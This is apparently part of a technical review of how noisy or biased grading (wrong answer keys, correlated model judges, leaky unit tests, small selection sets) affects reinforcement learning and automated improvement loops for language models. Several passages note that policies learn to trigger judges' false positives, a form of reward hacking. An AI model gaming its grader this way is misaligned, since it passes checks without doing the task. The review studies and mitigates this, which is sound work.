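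People may make similar mistakes when they write answer keys. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. A query might count orders when the question asks for customers. Zhu and Kang corrected the examples and trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. On a separately corrected test, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

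This comparison is more useful for practice because the errors are real and both versions start from the same examples. But it doesn't include a training run with random errors at the same rate, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from errors that repeat. The models also went through the 600 examples ten times, so each wrong answer key had ten chances to affect training. Some of the difference may reflect conventions that the two sets of corrections share, such as how to resolve an ambiguous question.

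### The kind of error and its rate

Some studies find that training tolerates a great deal of noise, and others find that noise is destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that these studies mostly tested different kinds of error. In their synthesis, random errors slow learning, false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and repeatable errors that it can't trigger either lower accuracy gradually or do little harm. The structure of the errors determines which of these outcomes occurs, and the error rate determines how severe it is. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger occur in real graders as well as in planted rules, since policies have learned to trigger those of model judges in several experiments.

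The arithmetic experiments strongly support the rule. The random grader that accepted half of all wrong answers did much less harm than the grader that accepted only wrong answers slightly to one side of the right one, even though the random grader made far more errors at the start.

Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random 30% of questions, although those errors followed no pattern that it could exploit. With wrong answer keys, the error rate itself can decide the outcome. Qwen3-4B improved clearly at 70% but got worse at 90% with the same kind of error. The results for the four phrases in the table above don't match Gupta and Joshi's more specific suggestion that the drop in accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The phrase with the largest product, "to the result", reduced accuracy far less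 than "reason step by" did.

The unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* are the hardest case to fit with the other results. They accept the same wrong programs every time, so their errors are repeatable false positives, the kind that caused plateaus and collapse in arithmetic. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained for 400 steps with either the original tests, about three per problem, or about 105 extra tests per problem. The model trained with the original tests received 8.4 points more reward during training, but it scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems, with a 90% interval from 0.7 points lower to 0.4 higher.

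Part of the explanation is that the model had little to learn from the errors. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same sorts of mistake. Many of the apparent errors also did not come from the original tests. A check of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones confirmed only 48% as wrong. The others included correct programs that the extra tests rejected.

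The small gap is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Training improved the model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new problems from the same collection, so a loss of 0.7 points would be at least about a quarter of the gain. A stronger model, or the same model trained for longer, might also find a pattern that this one did not.

Gupta and Joshi classify these false positives as ones the policy couldn't exploit. Their evidence is largely the outcome of training, so the classification would not have helped anyone choosing tests beforehand. An audit that took little compute did give some warning. The researchers drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The problems' ranking by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false positives during training. The audit could therefore be used to locate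 the errors in advance, but not to predict whether training would make them more common.

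## Averaging judgements and other repairs to the grading signal

The obvious way to repair a noisy grading signal is to grade each output several times and train on the average. How much this helps depends on whether the errors in those grades are independent.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that each of $k$ readings has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors in any two readings have a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then behaves like the sum of two parts. All the readings share one part, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and each reading has its own independent part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the other by $k$, so the average has an error variance of

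$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0, four readings cut the variance to a quarter. If $\rho$ is 0.44, four readings cut it only to 58%, nine cut it to 50%, and no number of readings can bring it below 44%. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the average gives the number of independent readings that would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.44, nine readings are worth two independent ones.

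When the errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ readings, where $R$ is the reliability of one:

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Averaging four readings raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8, because it multiplies the ratio of real variance to error variance by four. A judge with a reliability of 0.58 on one model's drafts, as in the earlier example, would reach 0.85 with four readings. For the drafts of nearly equal quality, where reliability was only 0.014, it would take about 70 readings to reach 0.5.

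Repeated readings by one judge share all of that judge's repeatable errors, and averaging them removes only the random part. A panel of different judges also averages out repeatable errors that the judges don't have in common. In Sunkavalli's data on practice exam essays, random variation made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, and particular judges' reactions to particular essays made up another 14.3%. If the same judges grade every essay, their overall harshness doesn't affect the ranking. Leaving out the small effect of essay topic, these errors remain:

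| Gradings per essay | Remaining error, as a share of the variance of single scores |
|---|---|
| One judge, once | 22.1% |
| One judge, nine times | 15.2% |
| Three judges, three times each | 5.6% |
| Nine judges, once each | 2.5% |

For the same number of gradings, nine judges leave about a sixth of the error that one judge leaves. But the table overstates the benefit of panels because it omits any errors that all the judges share. Those errors can only be measured against an outside standard.

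### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's judgement as wrong when it disagreed with their majority.

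The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine judges equalled 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers where one answer in each pair is known to be better, they equalled 2.0, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The first five judges supplied 90% of what all nine did.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. When the judges all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with roughly 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates.

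The panel also did not clearly beat its best judge, which scored 71.8% on these pairs. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a team usually needs an answer key to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so a team that would otherwise have picked one at random would gain an average of 4.5 points by using the panel.

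Some of the shared errors may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, and judges that all chose a reasonable minority reading would be counted as making the same mistake. Shuffling each judge's errors among sentences with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the correlation between judges' errors to 0.06. General difficulty therefore explains little of the original correlation, but this test can't rule out that the judges tended to choose the same minority readings.

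Newer judges don't seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different providers on RewardBench, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the panel with the highest effective number of votes did not always have the most accurate majority, because weaker judges also make more errors.

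### Another reading or another prompt

Money spent on a second reading could instead pay for outputs to new prompts. For a simple comparison, let $V$ be the variance that one prompt contributes to the update for reasons other than grading, such as the luck of which outputs the policy wrote. Let $E$ be the variance from random grading error when the grader reads each output once. With $n$ prompts and $m$ readings per output, the update has a variance of

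$$\frac{V+E/m}{n}$$

Let $c$ be the cost per prompt of writing the outputs and training on them, and $g$ the cost of grading them once. For a fixed budget, a second reading beats additional prompts only if

$$\frac{E}{V}>\frac{2g}{c}$$

This leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so it is only a guide.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic timings for training a model on open-ended medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric of 11.5 criteria on average, one criterion per call, for a total of 5,888 calls per training step. Writing the answers and updating the policy took 55 seconds per step, and grading took 60. With these timings, grading each answer twice is worthwhile only if grading noise contributes more than 2.2 times as much variance as everything else. With a faster judge that took 18 seconds,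 the threshold falls to 0.65.

Adding new prompts can also help when a judge misreads a particular answer every time. Grading that answer again repeats the mistake, but the judge's errors on answers to other prompts may go in other directions and cancel out. Neither regrading nor adding prompts helps with a bias that runs across prompts, such as a preference for long answers.

Re-grading makes more sense when each output takes a lot of time or compute to produce, such as a model that trains for hours, or when someone has to make a decision about a particular output. It can also help when prompts are scarce, although a training run that repeats the same prompts many times grades new answers on each pass, so some averaging happens anyway.

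To test repeated readings, Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 8, 16 or 32 scores per answer from the same judge, using the most common score as the reward. When this judge graded the same answers repeatedly, the correlation between any two of its rankings was typically about 0.59. If that correlation is treated as the reliability of a single score, averaging sixteen scores should raise the reliability to about 0.96.

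The trained model's win rate against its starting version rose from 53.2% with one score per answer to 54.6% with sixteen, then dipped with 32. The most common score is a less efficient summary than the mean, and the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. These runs used MaxRL, a variant of GRPO that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO reached 56.9% with one score per answer, so changing the algorithm raised the win rate more than grading each answer sixteen times did.

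### Panels and pooled replies in training

By 2023, researchers were already training several reward models on the same preference data and using their average or lowest score as the reward. This reduces errors caused by random variation in a single training run, but the models still share any errors they learn from the data.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach with pairs of model judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics. Their full method, RaRE, changes the plain average in two ways.

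The first change is confidence weighting. Before a judge writes a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit. The method averages the ratings under those probabilities and weights the judge by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and another is split evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. Using the probabilities also removes the random error from sampling a single digit, without extra calls to the judge.

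The second change stops disputed outputs from affecting the update. If the judges' ratings of an output differ by more than a set amount, the method replaces that output's reward with the mean of its group, so the output's advantage is zero.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
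| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed outputs dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average, disputed outputs dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both changes | 0.364 |

The plain average performed better than the weaker judge but worse than the stronger one. This is unsurprising, because a plain average weights both equally. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.44, their average is more precise than the better judge only when the weaker judge's error variance is less than about 1.8 times the better judge's.

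Neither change worked reliably by itself. Confidence weighting alone did slightly worse than either of its judges. Dropping disputed outputs helped one pair of judges, but without confidence weighting the other pair did much worse than either of its judges.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues chose the cutoff for disputed outputs by its score on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The score was 0.314 with no outputs dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Removing 2% of the data seems too small a change to do so much harm, so luck in training probably explains part of the variation. Their confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. Picking the best cutoff on questions from the same benchmark can also inflate the reported improvement, an effect known as the winner's curse.

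On graduate-level science questions, they chose the cutoff using separate questions and trained each model five times. The full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also warn that dropping disputed outputs could discard cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

Pooling has stronger support where the noise comes from choosing one human answer out of several. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend titles in response to Reddit requests (*ReMaRk*, the project page for *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*). Several people usually reply to a request, and they mostly name different titles. The standard method, Rank-GRPO, draws one of the replies and rewards a model's list for matching it. A good list can therefore score badly if the drawn reply came from someone with unusual taste.

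Most of the variance in advantages (85%) came from which reply the method drew. In more than half of the comparisons, all the model's lists got the same score, so the algorithm learned nothing. ReMaRk instead rewards a title if anyone who replied named it, and samples every request equally often. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, it matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step performance in 25% to 53% as many steps.

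A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If only 15% of the variance in advantages is signal, and both methods scale their advantages to the same size, the signal in the noisy version is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 times as strong as in the clean version. The clean version should then need about 39% as many steps.

The gain grew with the number of people who had replied to a request, and on requests with one reply there is nothing to pool. When Li and colleagues trained pairs of models until neither improved, ReMaRk was never significantly worse than Rank-GRPO. In four of seven pairs, it reached Rank-GRPO's best result with 18% to 63% of the computing time. Removing random error seems to have saved a great deal of training but mostly left the final result unchanged. Unusually, it also required no new human judgements, because the extra ones were already in the data.

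### Whether a better judge trains a better model

Replacing the judge is an alternative to combining several judges. Zhou and colleagues compared five judges on 940 rubric criteria that experts had also marked, then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the model scored 23.4 on a 500-question sample of HealthBench and 48.0 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

| Judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) | HealthBench score after training | LLMEval-Med score after training |
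|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The judge with the lowest agreement trained the weakest model, and the one with the highest trained the strongest. In between, two judges with the same kappa of 0.74 produced models 7.7 points apart on HealthBench, while raising kappa from 0.76 to 0.80 added almost nothing. With 940 criteria, each kappa has a sampling error of roughly 0.02, which is too large to distinguish 0.74 from 0.76.

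Kappa also counts all mistakes alike, but training depends on whether the judge ranks answers to the same prompt correctly and whether its mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Two judges with the same kappa can differ greatly in both respects.

Training with the weakest judge, which was the same model as the untrained policy, still produced about two thirds of the gain from training with the strongest judge. Some of that gain may not come from the judge, since the method also shows parts of the rubric to the policy early in training.

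Switching to the faster judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut grading time from 60 to 18 seconds per step but lowered the final score by 7.5 points. Zhou and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is 23% of the 33 points gained with the slower judge.

A good judge can't make up for a bad rubric. When Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the criteria at random and trained with ordinary rubric rewards, the final HealthBench score fell from 52.0 to 43.2. Adding vague criteria instead lowered it to 43.7. When they reversed the sign of every criterion, so that good behaviour lost points, the score fell to 4.3, far below where the model started. No form of averaging would repair these faults, because every judge uses the same faulty rubric each time it grades.

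Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the judge fixed and changed how it gave its verdicts. They trained two small policies with two judges on medical and scientific questions, for eight training settings in total, and tested each on two benchmarks. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models.

Asking the judge to rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight, even though they made that judge less accurate in all four settings where accuracy was measured. A judge can therefore give less accurate individual verdicts and still supply a more useful reward. Ratings also produced fewer ties between answers to the same prompt, so the algorithm could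 learn from more groups of answers, and they were more repeatable in seven of eight settings across the two judges.

Two other changes each moved accuracy and training results in the same direction. When the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, the resulting policy was the best in 12 of 16 comparisons, against three each for explaining first and for giving no explanation. This format was also the most accurate in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. Checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, as Liao and colleagues found with long lists of rules.

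Many of these differences are small. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, for instance, the better of the two policies scored 0.269 on HealthBench with ratings and 0.261 with true-or-false verdicts. The three models that supplied the reference verdicts probably share errors, so a judge that agrees with them more often isn't necessarily more accurate. The experiment is still good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is an incomplete guide to choosing a judge for training.

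### Correcting for known error rates

Other repairs adjust the scores or the update and leave the grader as it is. If a team knows how often a pass/fail grader errs, it can rescale the rewards so that their averages are right. With a false positive rate of $\rho^+$, a false negative rate of $\rho^-$ and an observed reward $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

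The denominator is Youden's index, $J$. For a grader that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, $J$ is 0.6, so an accepted output gets a reward of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.5. Correct outputs then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because shifting and scaling all the rewards in a group leaves every advantage unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect grader, which they get by subtracting the variance that the errors add.

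In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This scales the signal and the noise equally, so it adds no information about which outputs are right. If the error rates are the same for all prompts, the correction is equivalent to taking larger steps and multiplying the KL penalty by $J$. This is useful because, in theory, noise lowers the final accuracy when the penalty is fixed, but a team could get the same effect by tuning the step size and the penalty directly.

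The results fit this interpretation. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.8% on school arithmetic problems without the correction and 71.0% with it. With a perfect grader and no correction, it reached only 65.7%. Removing grading errors can't explain why the corrected run beat the error-free one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the original penalty or step size was not the best for this model.

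They then used real reward models and estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training problems. Gains with Dr. GRPO ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points on arithmetic and from 0.1 to 1.5 points on code. For the error-rate estimate, they created wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by changing numbers. A reward model may grade these differently from a policy's own mistakes.

Their GRPO runs also happen to indicate how much results vary by chance. Applying only the reward formula should change nothing, for the reason above. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without the formula and 72.8% with it. If the two runs were equivalent, chance alone can move a result by 3.7 points, which is more than the 2.7 points that the full correction gained over the uncorrected run.

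A single pair of error rates describes a grader poorly when its errors depend on the question. If a wrong answer key makes $J$ negative for one problem, dividing by the positive average $J$ makes the update larger but leaves it in the wrong direction. Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong answer keys with corrections did no better than basic GRPO. Separate error rates for each question could work in principle, but estimating them would require checked answers to every question, and the team could use those answers to correct the key.

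### Limiting the damage from a bad reading

When scores run from 1 to 10, one wrong score can distort the advantages of a whole group. Suppose four of eight answers deserve a 7 and four deserve an 8. With correct scores, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the judge gives one of the better answers a 1, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 0.5 to 2.2, and the gap in advantage between the remaining 8s and the 7s shrinks from 2.0 to 0.46.

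ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, splits each score into a series of pass/fail questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? It computes an advantage for each question separately and adds them up with weights $w_k$:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if answer $i$ scored at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that question. The weights are higher for questions that about half the group passes, and one version also reduces the weight of questions below the group's median score.

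Splitting the score is not enough. In the example, with equal weights and the final advantages rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the 8s and the 7s is 0.32, even smaller than with GRPO. The misgraded answer fails six easy questions that every other answer passes, and each failure lowers its advantage. The first weighting raises the gap to 0.75 and the second raises it to 1.12. The benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to the low end of the scale, where most of the group passes. The misgraded answer still gets by far the lowest advantage, so the method protects the other answers better than the misgraded one.

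The second weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 56.9% to 58.1% compared with GRPO, and from 53.2% to 57.2% compared with MaxRL. Across two models and two algorithms, average scores on three benchmarks rose by a relative 1.2% to 3.3% with no extra grading. The direction is consistent, but gains of about one percentage point over GRPO are small enough for differences between training runs to matter.

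Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, instead try to identify groups whose updates can't be trusted. The effect of a grading error on the policy depends on how the outputs' parameter changes combine, and two gradings of the same group can even push the policy in opposing directions. The method has three steps:

1. Before training, the judge grades a large set of saved groups twice. The differences determine a range of advantages that should contain those from a second grading at a chosen rate.
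2. During training, the judge grades each group once. The method checks whether the planned update would agree in direction with the updates from all the advantages in that range, and if necessary moves it towards a more cautious one.
3. The method skips groups that fall short of a threshold. A separate set of twice-graded groups determines the threshold, so that with high confidence at most 8% of accepted updates would reverse direction under a second grading.

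Qwen3.5-4B trained this way averaged 60.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.4 for GRPO. About 70% of groups produced an update, and 4.7% of those updates would have reversed. When Huang and colleagues skipped the same number of groups at random, 15.4% of updates would have reversed and the average was 54.8, so the benefit came from which groups the method skipped. Each step took about a quarter longer than with GRPO.

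The main comparison doesn't include a run that averages two gradings of every output, so it can't show whether the more elaborate method's added complexity is justified. The method also relies on two gradings by the same judge. If the judge overrates confident answers both times, the gradings agree and the update passes the check.

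## Measurements of automated improvement loops: reported and real gains

Training spreads grading errors over thousands of small updates. A keep-if-better loop makes far fewer decisions, and any luck in the score of a version it keeps is counted as progress. Researchers can measure this overstatement by scoring the final version on held-out items, which the loop never used to decide what to keep. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set (the items the loop did use) minus the gain on the held-out items. A loop can have a large overstatement and still make real progress, so the two need to be measured separately.

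### One loop, step by step

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which a coding agent tries to improve the training script of a small language model. According to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, the agent repeats this cycle:

1. It reads its instructions and thinks of a change, such as a deeper network.
2. It edits the training script and saves the edit.
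3. It runs the script, which trains a model for five minutes.
4. It reads the model's score.
5. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version.

The score is the validation loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* calls the fixed five-minute run time the clever part, because every run gets the same time and the same measure whatever the agent changes. About a hundred runs fit into a night.

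In this cycle each version gets one run, and the best score so far is the one to beat. If a hundred runs in a row were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the loop would still keep about four changes on average, and its best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than its first.

Measurements of the noise are scarce. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper about paying people who contribute to such loops, reports a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte across 26 five-minute runs of a version for Apple computers. Two real changes had effects about 3 and 9 times as large, so single runs would usually detect them. The paper also cites a study by Mengye Ren with 693 runs of unchanged code, in which a check with one random seed would have accepted about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

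One overnight session of autoresearch lowered the loss by 0.028, from 0.998 to 0.970. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation on the Apple machine, but the noise probably depends on the hardware, as does the amount of training that fits into five minutes. If the standard deviation on the original hardware were about 0.011, luck alone would produce a gain of this size over a hundred runs. A warm-up period and a particular random seed that had looked helpful in one session did not help in another.

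### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran improvement loops and measured both the reported and the real gain. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, it was given the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final score with accuracy on 600 held-out items.

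The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages to a bank into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. They used eight random seeds per setting and took the example mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. All figures are in percentage points:

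| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, question types | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, arithmetic | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high in every setting with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not for bank messages (p = 0.058). In that setting, loops with 16 items raised their selection-set scores by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

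The effect on real progress was less consistent. On question types, the larger set led to a better final instruction in 15 of 16 paired runs. On arithmetic, the 1.6-point difference was well within the noise, and on bank messages no set size produced a gain.

Although the loops with 16 items fell behind on question types, they did not accept a greater share of harmful changes. Across eight runs, the smaller model's loops accepted 22 changes with 16 items, of which 4 were harmful, and 46 changes with 256 items, of which 8 were harmful. The loops with 256 items accepted about twice as many good changes, partly because a set of 16 items can't register a gain of less than 6.25 points. A rewrite that is truly 2 points better often gets the same score as the current version, so the loop rejects it.

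Better measurement helps only if there are good changes to find. In earlier runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items. On question types, 75% to 100% of first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction, depending on the model. Across all tasks, 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. The decline was milder in public logs of loops that edit machine-learning code, where Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, found that the share of helpful changes fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on.

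Better proposals can increase the real gain more than better scoring does. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the real gain on question types was 26.1 points with only 16 items, compared with 24.2 points when the smaller model wrote its own with 256 items.

Hu and Tang also used these fully scored runs to test the theory that the winner keeps a share of its measured lead equal to the reliability of the scores. They picked the best rewrite of each round on part of the held-out data and measured its lead again on the rest. With 16 items, winners kept between 1% and 51% of their lead, depending on the setting. The formula for normal distributions predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, and using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034.

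### Why reused items change the picture

That test drew new items for each comparison, but the loops scored every rewrite on the same items. When items are reused, the random error from selecting them recurs in every comparison.

A lucky version is then hard to replace. Suppose the current instruction is right 70% of the time but got 14 of the 16 items right, where about 11 would be typical. Treat each new instruction's results as independent of the current one's. These are the chances that it scores higher:

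| True accuracy of the new instruction | Same 16 items, current version keeps its 14 | Fresh items for both |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (no better) | 3% | 42% |
| 80% (clearly better) | 14% | 67% |

The old score blocks most useful changes as well as most useless ones, which is the lock-in that Hu and Tang suspect. The lock-in weakens if new versions share the current version's luck, as they may when they are rewrites of the same text.

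Their measurements are consistent with lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round exceeded the real effects by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly the 9.0 predicted by the model for fresh items. For changes accepted later, against a version the loop had already selected, the excess was 5.2 points, compared with a prediction of 9.7. The errors still accumulated, and the average overstatement of the current version's total gain rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

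It is unclear whether lock-in blocked many real improvements. In the fully scored runs, which used 256 selection items, 16% of rewrites in rounds 11 to 20 did better on the held-out items, but only 1.7% did on the selection set. Most of the held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of that measurement, so many may not have been real.

The real gain was smaller when Hu and Tang drew new items in every round, in a test with 64 items on question types. It was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for loops that reused their items. The loops with new items accepted twice as many changes (33 instead of 16 over three runs), and 39% of those changes were harmful, compared with 25%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a loop with fresh items steadily accepts bad changes. However, the result comes from only one setting with three runs, and the loops with new items also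 had fewer usable rewrites to choose from.

### Buying more search with a noisier test

GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, has a model reflect on failures and propose better instructions. It keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one with the best score on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. Hu and Tang ran it with a 4-billion-parameter model doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. After 1,000 scored answers, the average gains over five runs were:

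| Task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Question types | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| Question types | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Bank messages | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Bank messages | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Bank messages | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Arithmetic | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Arithmetic | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Arithmetic | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

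On question types with 16 items, about half of the 38.8-point gain was real. The returned instruction's score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting instruction's score happened to be about 5.5 points too low on those items, which inflated the gain further. These figures come from the scores GEPA uses to choose its result. The published gains don't have this flaw because GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

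The real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set, which counts against a simple rule that better measurement means more progress. Fully scoring a candidate takes 256 answers with the large set and 16 with the small one. By 1,000 answers, GEPA with 256 items had found three candidates. By 2,250 answers it had found nine, compared with 91 for GEPA with 16 items, but the real gains on question types were 19.0 and 18.5 points respectively. The small set made each choice less reliable but allowed ten times as many candidates, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The comparison counts only scored answers, which favours the small set, because GEPA with 16 items also made about ten times as many calls to the large model that writes the instructions.

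MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, allows the effect of precision to be separated from that of search. It writes a fixed list of 16 instructions and then searches among them, so testing on fewer items does not give it more instructions to try. On question types, the version with 256 items gained 11.4 real points and the version with 16 gained 5.8, but the reported gains were almost identical, at 12.1 and 11.2 points. Noise removed about half of the real gain, and nobody could have detected this from the optimiser's own scores. Ties caused part of the loss. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates shared the top score and MIPROv2 returned the first, which was the instruction it had started with.

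A poor starting instruction leaves room for easy gains that even a noisy test can detect, so Hu and Tang also started GEPA from a strong instruction it had found in an earlier run. With 16 items, its validation scores rose by 25.0 points on both question types and bank messages, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. Simple keep-if-better loops with a strong start did worse with the small set. On question types, the reported gain with 16 items was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. The difference in real gains was suggestive but not firmly established.

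McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, used evolutionary search to combine small language models into pipelines that write, run and repair code. The search scored each of the 20 pipelines in a generation once, on 25 problems. McAndrews found that these single scores inflated results by 5% to 7% and favoured lucky pipelines over good ones.

To measure the winning pipeline properly, McAndrews ran it five times on all 164 benchmark problems. It solved 98.2 on average, compared with 94.0 for a simple hand-designed write-run-repair pipeline. Single runs varied by about three problems, and McAndrews does not consider the difference clearly significant. The search had mostly rediscovered the hand-designed pipeline. A more accurate score would have shown this sooner but would not necessarily have led to a better pipeline, since the search allowed only a narrow range of designs.

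### Apparent changes in a model that did not train

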